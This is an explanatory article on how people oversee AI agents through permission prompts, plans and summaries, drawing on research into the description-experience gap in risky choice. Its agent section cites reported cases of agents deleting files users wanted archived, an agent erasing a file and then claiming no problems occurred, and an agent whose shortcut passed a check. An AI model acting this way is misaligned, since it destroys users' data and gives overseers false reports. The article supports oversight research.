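# How people judge AI agents' actions from descriptions, and what changes when they see the outcomes

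## What an overseer sees, and two ways of learning about risk

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, such as editing files, running commands, filling in web forms and moving data between services. The people who supervise them work mostly from text. They read a proposed command, a plan or a summary of finished work and answer yes or no, usually before the consequences have arrived, and sometimes they never learn what the consequences were. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have compared the choices people make after reading about a risk with the choices they make after experiencing it. The choices differ systematically, most clearly when a rare outcome is possible, and researchers call the difference the description-experience gap. Whether this finding applies to people who approve agents' actions depends on what those people see and what the psychologists measured.

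### Agents and their overseers

An agent combines a large language model, which turns a goal in plain language into steps, with software that executes those steps using tools, memory and outside services. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh) calls this software an action layer. In coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the model proposes an action, such as reading a file or running a typed command. The surrounding program executes it and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that one session may run through hundreds of these rounds. The agent works on the user's machine with the user's privileges.

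A person who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to reach that goal, and what the agent does can drift from what the person wanted. An overseer is a person, usually not a specialist, who approves, rejects or rates what an agent does or proposes to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that the user and the overseer tend to be the same person, who is trying to finish some work while also judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to.

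### A request to delete old files

Suppose a team keeps its documents in a shared folder that is nearly full. One member asks an agent to clear out the old files. The agent looks through the folder, then stops and displays a command, with a choice of yes or no:

`find /shared/projects -type f -mtime +365 -delete`

The command deletes every file in this folder and its subfolders whose contents last changed more than a year ago. A programmer reads it in a couple of seconds and sees nothing odd, because it looks like what the user asked for.

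The user cannot tell from the prompt whether the command will delete twelve files or forty thousand. The command selects files by the date they were last changed, so a template that the team opens every week but never edits counts as old, as does a scanned contract that nobody has reason to edit. Files often keep their dates when someone unpacks an archive, so files that arrived yesterday may also qualify. The user also cannot tell from the prompt whether a backup exists, and the command bypasses the recycle bin.

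*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) discusses a similar request, to delete all the .tmp files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the user has organised the project and works with it, which a list of forbidden commands cannot capture. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) judged risk partly by the type of action, and regarded deletion as risky, but they also considered the consequences and whether they could undo them. The prompt above includes no information about either.

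The team is invented, but agents do cause accidents of this kind. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, leaving out cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Of the reports that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 39% concerned deletion. Some agents deleted files that the user had asked them to archive or rename. In 40% of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover from the damage, the user could recover only partly or not at all. The reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because they include only incidents that people chose to publish.

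### Four points of review

An overseer might judge this deletion before any work starts, just before the command runs, after it has run, or much later as a rater of training data. In the first two cases, the overseer is answering an approval request, which is anything submitted to an overseer for a yes or no.

Many agents begin by listing the steps they intend to take. In a plan review, the overseer is asked to approve the whole list, and in the example one line might read "Remove files older than a year from the shared folder". The idea is easiest to object to at this stage, but the overseer has not yet seen the command, and the agent may not yet have looked in the folder. Agents also revise their plans when they hit errors or find gaps, so they may not follow the plan the overseer approved. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers nevertheless sometimes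 take an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

A permission prompt covers one action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific workflows with coding agents, in which the agent shows the user what it is about to do, such as changing a file or starting a workflow, and waits for an answer. Agents can read freely and edit inside the user's own workflow and data directories without asking, but writing anywhere else in the user's home directory always triggers a prompt. The system's designers have therefore decided in advance which actions an overseer gets to judge, and if they exempted a folder by mistake, the overseer would see no request when an agent edited it. Wang and colleagues found some form of approval during a run in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined in April 2026.

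The permission prompt is more exact than the plan because it shows the text the computer will execute, but it doesn't show what that text will do to the files. Some prompts seem too short to judge. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. They also reproduce a Codex prompt that may be too long for users to read. The user had asked to change one word in one file, and was given a dense script to approve, with an error check and a search, just to change that word.

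Fewer people face these prompts than a year ago. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or modifying files. This led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve over time. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of the company's plans have started in a mode where an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The manual prompts return if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

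Once the agent has finished, the overseer can read a trace, which records the agent's steps in order, or more often a short summary such as "Deleted 1,312 files, freed 40 GB." The effects now exist, but the overseer may still not see them. Traces are long. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents, leaving a log of 7,230 words. A good result can also come from a bad procedure. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent that had to average the walking speeds of a group of flies used one fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to walk at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the test, and the researchers found the error only when they went back over the steps.

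A summary is easier to read than a trace, but it is more likely to be wrong. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent erased a file and then wrote "No problems occurred". Other consequences take time to appear. The colleague who needs the scanned contract may not look for it until spring. In the reports that showed when users became aware of harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The 83% is probably too high for ordinary use, because people who never notice a loss do not report it. The cases in the last group came from security researchers. A consequence that the overseer never learns about is an unseen outcome. Refusing an action also leaves an outcome unseen, since a user who clicks no will not find out whether the deletion would have been harmless.

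Developers also use people's ratings of model outputs in training. A rater might see the request, the command and the closing summary, and score the agent's conduct without knowing whether anyone later needed the files.

### Description and experience

In all of these situations the overseer relies mainly on a description. *Experience and description* (Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga, 2018) defines a description as a full or partial summary of a situation in symbols (words, numbers or images), and experience as the understanding a person gains by interacting with the environment.

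In a decision from description, someone chooses after reading or hearing what may happen, often with stated probabilities. A decision from experience comes after observing outcomes one at a time, with no stated probabilities. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig give reading up on a medication's side effects as an example of learning from description and beta testing software as an example of learning from experience. Many ordinary choices are decisions from experience. For example, people decide whether to back up a hard drive based on how their own drives have behaved, and hardly anyone looks up failure rates first.

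Laboratory studies strip these situations down to gambles. A standard one, which appeared in 2004 in the work of Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offers a choice between $4 with probability 0.8 (and otherwise nothing) and $3 for certain. To compare the options, researchers compute the expected value, which is the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

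EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

For the gamble, this gives 0.8 × $4 + 0.2 × $0 = $3.20, compared with $3 for the sure thing. Expected value is a standard for comparison, and a sensible person may depart from it. The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that each extra sum of money adds less satisfaction than the one before. Calculating an expected value for the file deletion would require the probability that some file matters and the size of the loss, and the prompt gives neither.

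Hertwig, Barron and colleagues defined a rare event as one with a probability of 0.20 or less, a cutoff they said they chose "somewhat arbitrarily". The one-in-five chance of winning nothing in the gamble just qualifies, though few people would ordinarily call that rare. The same article opens with a much smaller risk, the roughly 1 in 14,000 chance that a child has a seizure after a routine vaccination. Serious agent failures may well be closer to that figure, or rarer, so it is not obvious how far results about one-in-five or one-in-ten events apply to them.

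*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) calls description and experience "poles on a continuum" and notes that a story keeps more of the original experience than a statistic does. For the shared folder, the bare command is near the description end. A colleague's account of the contract that vanished last year would be closer to experience, and a trial run on a copy of the folder, which the user can open to see what is gone, would be closer still. Losing the contract oneself is at the experience end.

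Moving along this range can change how well people reason. In *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences* (Schulze and Hertwig, 2022), adults were given problems that required them to revise a probability in light of new evidence. Those who read the figures as percentages solved 18% of the problems, while those who watched an experimenter deal out the same information as cards, one for each case, solved 79%. The cards stayed on the table, so nobody had to remember anything, and this group also worked with counts, which are known to make such problems easier. The experiment tested whether people calculated correctly, not how heavily they weigh a rare harm.

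Whoever writes a description also chooses what to leave out. Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga give the example of a weather forecaster who reports the average temperature but not how much it varies, and so decides what the listener needs. A permission prompt is unusual because the model that proposes the action also writes the text the overseer uses to judge it. A laboratory gamble lists every outcome with its probability, but many everyday descriptions give no probabilities, and the deletion prompt also omits the possible harm.

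### The puzzle

The textbook finding is that people who read about a rare event tend to choose as if it were more probable than it is, which researchers call overweighting. People who learn about it from experience tend to choose as if it were less probable than it is, which is called underweighting. Both terms describe choices, not the odds people would give if asked. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues illustrate the contrast with vaccination. Parents read that a seizure is possible. Their doctor knows the same statistic but has also vaccinated many children and seldom, if ever, seen one. The parents and the doctor may therefore disagree about the vaccine even though they agree on the facts.

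An overseer reading a permission prompt seems to be in much the same position as the parent, because the prompt is a description and harm is rare. If the textbook finding applied, overseers would worry too much about the lost contract and turn down harmless clean-ups. But by Anthropic's count, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are making mistakes, but it hardly suggests exaggerated fear. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, even though a plan is also a description and its consequences are even further off.

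## How the description-experience gap is measured, and how large it is

The claim that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them, and too little when they experience them, comes from laboratory experiments in which people choose between gambles. Researchers give one group a written description of two gambles, let another group learn about the same gambles by trying them, and compare the two groups' choices. The size of the gap varies with how people are allowed to try the gambles.

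### Learning by clicking

Participants who read the description choose once and usually get no feedback. In the experience conditions, participants see two unlabelled buttons. Each click draws one outcome at random from that button's fixed set of outcomes and probabilities. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, call this a "computerized money machine" and describe three versions of it.

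In the sampling paradigm, participants can press either of two buttons, in any order and as often as they like, and see the outcomes without winning or losing anything. When they feel they know enough, they pick one button and draw from it once for real money. They face the same two gambles as people who read descriptions and also make a single choice that counts, so only the way of learning is meant to differ. People also seem to search with some purpose. Spektor and Wulff (2024), in *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, analysed over a million clicks from 55 studies and found that 62.9% went to the button a person would press to discover outcomes not yet seen, compared with about 50% expected from random clicking.

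In the partial-feedback paradigm, every click adds to or subtracts from the participant's earnings, with no free trial stage, and the screen shows what the chosen button paid. The gambles are the same as in the description, but participants learn from outcomes, choose a hundred times or more instead of once, and watch their money go up and down. Unlike readers and samplers, they also face a conflict, because pressing the button that looks worse may cost them money but is the only way to learn more about it.

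The full-feedback paradigm removes that conflict by also showing what the other button would have paid. Participants learn equally about both options whichever button they press, although they still make many choices, each of which counts.

*Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions* (Barron and Erev, 2003) reported an early comparison, which used partial feedback. One problem was a choice between a gamble on $4 with probability 0.8 and a certain $3. People pressing buttons chose the gamble 63% of the time, whereas only 20% of readers had chosen it in a 1979 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The difference is big, but experience may not be responsible for it, because the button-pressers also made many choices, while the readers made one. The sampling paradigm can separate the two explanations, since samplers and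 readers both make one choice that counts.

*Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* objects to this comparison because the two groups differ in what they know as well as in how they learned it. A reader knows that the $3 is certain, but a sampler who has pressed a button seven times and received $3 each time can't rule out a different amount on the eighth press. The sampler may also never have seen one of the other button's outcomes.

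### The 2004 experiment

Hertwig and colleagues took six problems from Barron and Erev and ran them with free sampling. They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, half of whom read descriptions while the other half pressed buttons. Each student worked on three of the six problems, so every percentage in the table below comes from 25 people. The students received $4.50 for turning up, and each point they won or lost was worth 2 cents.

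The experimenters encouraged samplers to keep drawing until they felt confident. Most stopped early, with a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button. More than half finished with one button before they tried the other.

| Option with the higher expected value | Alternative | Rare event | Readers choosing the higher-value option | Samplers choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
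| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing (20%) | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
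| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and in all six problems the difference was in the direction expected if the rare event influenced samplers less than readers. Fewer samplers than readers chose the option with a rare good outcome, as in the last row, and fewer avoided the option with a rare bad outcome, as in the first row. Readers tended to gamble on rare gains and avoid rare losses, roughly like people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance, while samplers tended to pass up rare gains and risk rare losses.

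Each cell has only 25 people, so the percentages are rough. The 36-point difference in the third row has a margin of error of about 26 points either way, and the 20-point difference in the second row could be due to chance. The differences all go in the same direction, which is better evidence than any single row.

To find out whether experience or repetition produces the pattern, Hertwig and colleagues compared their samplers with Barron and Erev's button-pressers. The two groups' choices correlated at 0.93 across the six problems, so the researchers concluded that direct experience was responsible and repeated choice was unnecessary. But six problems are few for a correlation, and the choices can correlate highly even if the gap is larger in one group than in the other.

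A later experiment, *Description- versus experience-based choice*, compared all three paradigms with a description condition. It used 120 first-year psychology students and four problems, each with a risky and a safe option. Everyone who learned from buttons made exactly 100 draws, so the outcomes they saw came close to the true odds. The researchers counted how often people chose the option that looks better to someone who gives the rare event too little weight. Readers chose it 37.5% of the time, samplers 51.9%, people with partial feedback 76.3%, and people with full feedback 75%.

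The samplers differed from readers by about 14 points, and the feedback groups differed from readers by almost 40. The two feedback groups hardly differed from each other, which suggests that the conflict between learning and earning did not cause their larger gap. The paper attributes that gap to making many choices with money at stake. This weakens the earlier conclusion about repetition, at least for people who have seen a lot of outcomes. A result from one kind of experience may therefore not apply to another.

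### A sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32

The third problem in the table is about avoiding a rare harm. People chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32 points, otherwise losing nothing. The gamble has an expected loss of 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points, so the sure loss is better on average, but only by 0.2 points, or less than half a cent. Sixteen of the 25 readers accepted the sure loss, compared with seven of the 25 samplers.

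Suppose a person cares only about the number of points, and multiplies the loss of 32 by some weight w instead of its probability. They will prefer the sure loss of 3 if 32w is greater than 3, or w is above about 0.094. Someone who gambles has therefore chosen as if the chance of the big loss were below about 9.4%, and someone who takes the sure loss, as if it were higher.

Researchers call this as-if weighting. They infer the weight from the choice, and the person need not have any such number in mind. According to Hertwig and Erev, when experimenters ask samplers how often a rare outcome came up, the samplers' estimates tend to be about right or a little too high. Hertwig and Wulff stress that as-if weights also compare the choice with the true probability behind the button, which may be quite different from what the sampler saw. If a person clicks seven times and never sees the loss of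 32, gambling is a sensible response to what they saw, but it will look like underweighting in the data.

For choices from description, the usual account is cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. It replaces each probability with a decision weight. For a gamble with a single possible loss, the weight is

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ), with δ = 0.69 for losses.

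If δ were 1, every weight would equal its probability. At 0.69, the formula raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. A 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.04, a 10% chance gets 0.17 and an 80% chance gets 0.67. The weighted loss in the problem above is then 0.17 × 32, or about 5.4 points. That is worse than losing 3, so the theory predicts that people will choose the sure loss, as most readers did. Hertwig (2011), in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience*, cites a similar result with larger sums. The median participant considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a certain loss of $8, although the expected loss is only $5.

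The formula implies that people heavily overweight very rare events. It gives the 1-in-14,000 chance of a seizure after vaccination a weight of about 1 in 730, which is 19 times the actual probability. But the gambles that Tversky and Kahneman used in 1992 had no probabilities below 1%, so applying the formula to this example, or to agent failures rarer than 1%, is extrapolation.

In the full theory, each further point lost also hurts a little less than the one before. Using the 1992 estimates, a loss of x counts as x to the power 0.88, so losing 32 counts as about 21.1 and losing 3 as about 2.6. (The theory also multiplies losses so that they count more than gains, but the multiplier cancels out here because both options are losses.) The prediction for readers stays the same, since 0.17 × 21.1 is still more than 2.6. But the break-even weight rises from 0.094 to about 0.125, so a person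 who gives the 10% chance a weight of exactly 0.10 would now gamble.

This affects how much one can conclude from either group alone. The readers' caution is compatible with accurate weighting if people care only about points, and so is the samplers' gambling if people value losses as the theory describes. One can conclude more from the difference between the groups, because both faced the same amounts and there is no obvious reason for samplers to value points differently from readers.

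Researchers have also tried to measure the weights in experience directly by fitting functions like the one above to people's choices, often using the frequencies people actually saw. Wulff and colleagues collected 32 such analyses. Twelve found that people underweighted rare events, fourteen found that they overweighted them, and three found overweighting that was milder than in description. The other three found nearly accurate weighting or were inconclusive. It is therefore fair to say that people who learn from experience choose as if rare events were less likely than they truly are, but it is much less certain that they underweight rare events relative to how often they saw them.

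### The size of the gap across studies

Hertwig lists eleven comparisons from six articles, with gaps ranging from 7 to 36 points. The largest is from the original 2004 experiment. The gaps are average absolute differences, so a difference in the unexpected direction also adds to the gap. With 25 people in each group and no real effect, chance would typically produce an absolute difference of about 11 points, so the smaller figures need some caution.

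Wulff and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping track of direction. They obtained the raw data from almost every study they could find that used the sampling paradigm, including some unpublished work. The 80 data sets contained about 45,000 choices from experience by 4,400 people and about 31,000 choices from description by 2,208 people. They estimated the gap from the studies that had both conditions and let people decide when to stop sampling.

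Researchers measured the gap in two ways. First, they classified the rare event in each problem as good or bad, and checked whether people who sampled outcomes chose as if it mattered less than it did to people who read descriptions. Second, they predicted each choice with cumulative prospect theory, and measured how much worse the predictions were for people who sampled than for people who read. The average gap was 9.7 points by the first method and 13.4 by the second. Some signs suggested that studies with unfavourable results were missing, but correcting for this did not change the estimates. Only 21 of the 33 data sets showed the gap by the first method.

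The size of the gap depended most on the type of problem. Hertwig and Wulff's summary of the meta-analysis gives an average gap of 18.7 percentage points when people chose between a risky and a safe option, and 7 points when both options were risky. The meta-analysis itself reports about 20 points for problems with a safe option under either scoring method, and 2.1 or 7.5 points for problems with two risky options, depending on the method. The overall average is low because only 28% of the choices in the meta-analysis involved a safe option.

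Two risky options might produce a smaller gap because both may contain a rare event, in which case giving less weight to both could leave the preference unchanged. Another possible reason is that many of these problems could not have revealed a gap. Underweighting and overweighting rare events led to the same prediction in 40% of the choices between two risky options, compared with 13% of the choices that included a safe option. Two studies supplied more than half of the choices between risky options, so the estimate for these choices depends heavily on the problems those researchers picked.

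The gap also depends on how rare the event is. For probabilities of 5% or less, Hertwig and Wulff report an average gap of 13.3 points, which is lower than 18.7 only because it pools both types of problem. In problems with a safe option, the gap grew as the event became rarer. Wulff and colleagues put it at 23.5 points for the rarer half of their range (probabilities up to about 15%). Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference to the gap, but the gap shrank somewhat as participants worked through more problems.

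For partial feedback, Hertwig and Wulff report a gap of 22.7 points in choices between a risky and a safe option, and 7.9 points in choices between two risky ones. These figures are close to those for sampling, even though the two paradigms were far apart when everyone made 100 draws. This is probably because the meta-analysis covers people who sampled freely and often stopped early. It also has much less data on feedback, from only eight articles whose results ranged from a gap of 39 points to a slight reversal.

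### What the gap means for one person

A gap of 18.7 points is the difference between two groups in the share of people choosing an option. It does not mean that experience lowers anyone's estimate of a risk by that much. If the groups are otherwise alike, at least 18.7% of people would have chosen differently had they sampled outcomes instead of reading a description. The true share could be higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the average. In the problem with the loss of 32, anywhere from 36% to 92% of people might have switched. The experiment cannot narrow this range, because nobody in it did the same problem both ways.

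The gap also doesn't measure how often people choose wrongly. Most samplers in that problem chose the option with the lower expected value, but it was worse by less than half a cent, and someone who doesn't mind risk could reasonably pick either. Researchers deliberately use problems with nearly equal options, because a small change in how people weight a probability can then change their choice. If the possible loss had been 5 points instead of 32, with the same 10% probability, almost everyone in both groups would presumably have gambled, and the gap would have been close to zero even if the groups still weighted the probability very differently. So the meta-analysis figures can't be assumed to apply to decisions where one option is much better than the other.

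Choices also depended on what each person happened to see, which the average doesn't show. Of the 25 samplers who faced the possible loss of 32, which had a 10% probability, twelve saw it less than 10% of the time, and all twelve gambled. The other thirteen saw it at least 10% of the time, and seven of them (54%) took the sure loss. That is close to the 64% of readers who did the same, although the numbers are tiny. Knowing whether an experienced overseer has already seen a risky action go wrong would therefore help predict how that person will respond to a request for a similar one.

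## Why rare events count for less when people learn from experience

All twelve samplers who saw the loss of 32 less often than its true rate gambled. This points to the simplest explanation of the gap, which is that many people who learn from experience have seen the rare event only a few times or never. Researchers largely agree that this explains a good part of the gap in sampling experiments. They disagree about the rest, which may come from memory, a dislike of unknown odds or the form in which people take in the odds.

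### Small samples

If an event has probability p, the chance that a person never sees it in n independent draws is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Someone who draws five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing an event with probability p = 0.1. With seven draws, about the number people took from each button in the 2004 experiment, the chance of never seeing it is 48%, and for a one-in-forty event it is 84%. People can hardly give much weight to an outcome they have never seen, and in many experiments nobody has told them it exists.

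On average, people who draw small samples see rare events at their true frequency. Someone who sees a one-in-ten event once in seven draws has seen it too often, 14% of the time, but across many people such errors cancel out. Their effects on choices may not. *Experience and rationality under risk* (Aydogan and Gao, 2020) gives an example in which half of a group never see the event in five draws and the other half see it once, so the average frequency is 10%. Suppose everyone weights these frequencies as cumulative prospect theory predicts for losses. Those who never saw the event give it no weight and the others give their 20% a weight of 0.26, for an average of 0.13. People who read that the probability is 10% would give it a weight of 0.17. Those who sampled therefore seem to care less about the event, even though both groups weight any given frequency in the same way.

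Craig Fox and Liat Hadar made the best-known case for this explanation in 2006. They reanalysed the 2004 data, replacing the true probabilities with the frequencies each person had seen, and found that prospect theory then fitted the samplers' choices well (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014, *Beware of black swans*). If Fox and Hadar are right, samplers and readers think about risk in much the same way but have different information.

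But when Ungemach, Chater and Stewart made people sample every outcome in proportion to its true probability, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. Sampling error also can't explain the gap of almost 40 points among people who made 100 draws with feedback.

### A few remembered cases

A person who has seen a hundred outcomes may still consult only a few of them. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, sets out the hypothesis that people choose as if they had drawn a handful of past outcomes from memory and picked the option with the better average. The formula for small samples then applies to the handful. More than half of all handfuls of size k miss an event of probability p if

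k < log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

If an event happens one time in twenty, a random sample of up to 13 trials will more likely than not miss it. Someone who relies on a few remembered trials could therefore see the event five times in a hundred and still choose, most of the time, as if it never happened.

Researchers can't directly observe which past experiences people draw on when they choose, so the evidence that people rely on only a few comes from how well models predict their choices. De Palma and colleagues mention two competitions to predict choices in feedback experiments, and both winning models were based on the assumption that people rely on a small set of past experiences. The main alternative is a running average in which recent outcomes count for more. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* compared the two approaches on one data set and found that a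 model of random draws from memory better predicted both overall choice rates and individual decisions. People's choices therefore look as if they came from random draws, but this doesn't prove that people actually draw on memory that way.

People's response to a rare event weakens over the next few trials and then strengthens again, a pattern researchers call wavy recency. Erev reports that the sensible response, avoiding the gamble after a loss or choosing it after a gain, was least common three trials after the event and most common 11 to 16 trials after it. A running average of recent outcomes could explain why rare events count for less, because they are seldom among the last few outcomes, but it does not explain this wave. If people relied mainly on recent outcomes, a rare loss would put them off most on the very next trial, and the effect would then fade. *Learning in settings with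 partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* found a similar wave after rare gains. People took the risk fairly often on the next trial, least often on the one after that, and then increasingly often for about 15 trials. After rare losses, the wave appeared only when people also saw what the option they had not chosen would have paid.

One explanation is that people look for patterns. Erev gives the example of a button that has repeated the payoffs −1, −1, −1, +2 for 15 trials, so the last three were all −1. Another button always pays 0. The first button has lost an average of 0.4 points per trial, but most people would press it next because a +2 followed each of the three earlier runs of −1. They would be relying on only three of the 15 past trials, which is a good choice if the pattern is real.

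Most laboratory gambles have no pattern, so relying on past moments that resemble the present leads people astray. For example, a person might choose between 0 for certain and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 10. The gamble loses 0.1 points on average. Suppose that on trial 64 the person thinks back to earlier moments when the last three outcomes were the same as they are now. If none of the three was a loss, there will be about 44 such moments, and the gamble's average result over them will be positive about half the time. If one of the three was a loss, there will be fewer than five. So few cases often include no loss, and their average is positive about 59% of the time. A recent loss therefore makes the gamble more likely to look better than the certain 0.

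*Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* points out that searching for patterns takes more mental effort than remembering the latest outcomes, so relying on small samples needn't be a sign of laziness or poor memory. When an environment really does change in response to what people do, they tend to pay too little attention to the changes. Erev admits this is puzzling if people are always looking for patterns.

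How people search may also matter. According to de Palma and colleagues, Hills and Hertwig found that samplers who often switched between buttons tended to choose the one that won more rounds, however large the wins. In the problem with the loss of 32, the gamble beats the sure loss of 3 in nine rounds out of ten, so counting rounds won favours the gamble. People who drew several times from one button before moving on paid more attention to rare, extreme outcomes and chose more like readers. But the samplers decided how often to switch, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

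### Unknown odds

People who learn from experience have to estimate the odds, which a description would have told them. Economists call this uncertainty about the odds ambiguity, and many people dislike it. In the urn problems that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, people prefer to bet on an urn whose contents they know over one with unknown contents.

Kopsacheilis (2017), in *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, discusses an experiment by Abdellaoui, L'Haridon and Paraschiv that seems to show this effect. People who learned the odds by sampling were consistently less willing to bet than people who read them, and the experimenters attributed the difference to ambiguity.

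Ambiguity may well affect these choices, but it can't be the main reason for the gap between samplers and readers. A general dislike of unknown odds should push samplers towards the sure option. They do gamble less than readers when the rare event is a prize, but they gamble more when it is a loss. Aydogan and Gao also cite two studies in which people gave rare events even more weight after sampling than after reading, much as people do in other experiments with unknown odds.

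### Percentages and sequences

The description "32 with probability 0.1; 0 otherwise" gives the two outcomes about equal space. Ten draws from the same gamble might produce 0 nine times and 32 once. If people give more weight to whatever takes up more of their attention, they will give the rare outcome more weight when they read the description than when they see the draws.

Fox and colleagues tested this without any sampling in 2013, as de Palma and colleagues describe. They offered people $150 if a twelve-sided die landed on 1 or 2. People who read the offer in that form chose as prospect theory predicts. Others saw a table with one line for each face of the die ("$150 if the die rolls 1", "$0 if the die rolls 3" and so on), and they showed the opposite pattern, much like people who learn from experience. Fox and colleagues could also make people who sampled choose like people who read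 a description. They let people draw coloured cards and told them only afterwards how much each colour was worth, so that people thought about the overall share of each colour. The format of a description can therefore produce something like the gap between description and experience, even when nobody learns from experience.

People also seem to remember odds differently depending on whether they read them or learn them from experience. Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, gave samplers 8 or 10 draws per option that matched the true odds exactly, then asked people to estimate the odds as a percentage and as a frequency. Samplers were more accurate with frequencies. Readers were more accurate with percentages for medium and large probabilities, but almost perfect with both formats for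 small ones, where the gap between description and experience matters most. The results show how people store the odds, but not whether this changes what they choose.

### Four causes in one experiment

Most of these studies tested one cause at a time and used different gambles and procedures. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four causes together. They randomly assigned 198 people to five groups. Everyone valued the same gambles, such as a 10% chance of winning £16. The colours in a deck of 40 cards determined the odds.

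The first group read the odds as percentages. The second turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on the screen while choosing. The third did the same without the record. The fourth turned over all 40 cards and had the record, but wasn't told that this was the whole deck. The fifth was like the fourth but saw only 18 cards. Comparing certain pairs of groups isolates one cause at a time.

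People chose five times between each gamble and a sure sum of money, and the researchers used these choices to work out how much the gamble was worth to them. Someone gives a rare event extra weight if they value a gamble with a rare prize above its expected value, or a gamble with a rare disappointment below it. The table shows how much this extra weight, measured in pounds, fell with each change. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the change had no effect.

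| Change | Fall in extra weight | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Cards with a full record, instead of percentages | £0.46 | 0.38 |
| No record on the screen | £0.41 | 0.40 |
| No assurance that the cards were the whole deck | £0.57 | 0.24 |
| 18 cards instead of 40 | £0.93 | 0.05 |
| 18 cards, rare colour appearing too often | £0.05 | 0.83 |
| 18 cards, rare colour appearing too seldom | £2.26 | below 0.001 |

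The effect is by far the largest in the last row, where people had seen too little of the rare colour. When only one card in 40 has that colour, someone who draws 18 cards misses it 55% of the time. Yet on average people saw it in 2.8% of their draws, close to the true 2.5%. A group can therefore have roughly accurate information on average and still underreact to a rare event.

Cubitt and colleagues first used a simple count of choices and found an overall gap of 9.35 percentage points between readers and everyone else, almost the same as the average in the meta-analysis. They also estimated how people weighted the odds, allowing for how each person valued money. People who saw the whole deck generally gave rare events too much weight, as readers did. In an earlier study by Kopsacheilis, 79 people who could sample as much as they liked also overweighted rare events relative to the frequencies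 they had seen, though less than readers did. A record on the screen narrowed the gap.

The other three causes may still matter. Each group had only about 40 people, and the estimates for format, memory and ambiguity are all in the expected direction, though only roughly a fifth to a quarter as large as the estimate in the last row. Samplers without a record also gave a 2.5% chance of a prize clearly less weight than readers did, which suggests that memory plays some part. The design may also have hidden an effect of format, because people saw colours first and learned what they were worth later. In the work of Fox and colleagues, that procedure made samplers choose like readers.

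### Giving both groups the same information

Aydogan and Gao avoided the problem with colours by marking each ball with an amount of money. In their study of 89 students, some read what was in urns of 20 balls, while the others drew every ball, one at a time, without putting any back. The researchers had first measured how much each student valued different sums, so they could offer a sure amount that would be exactly as attractive as the gamble if the student weighted the odds accurately. Any preference for one or the other therefore revealed a bias.

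Students who drew the balls gave rare outcomes less weight than readers did (p = 0.03), but their choices at probabilities of 5%, 10%, 90% and 95% did not differ significantly from accurate weighting. In this experiment, experience mostly reduced the overweighting seen among readers, without turning it into underweighting.

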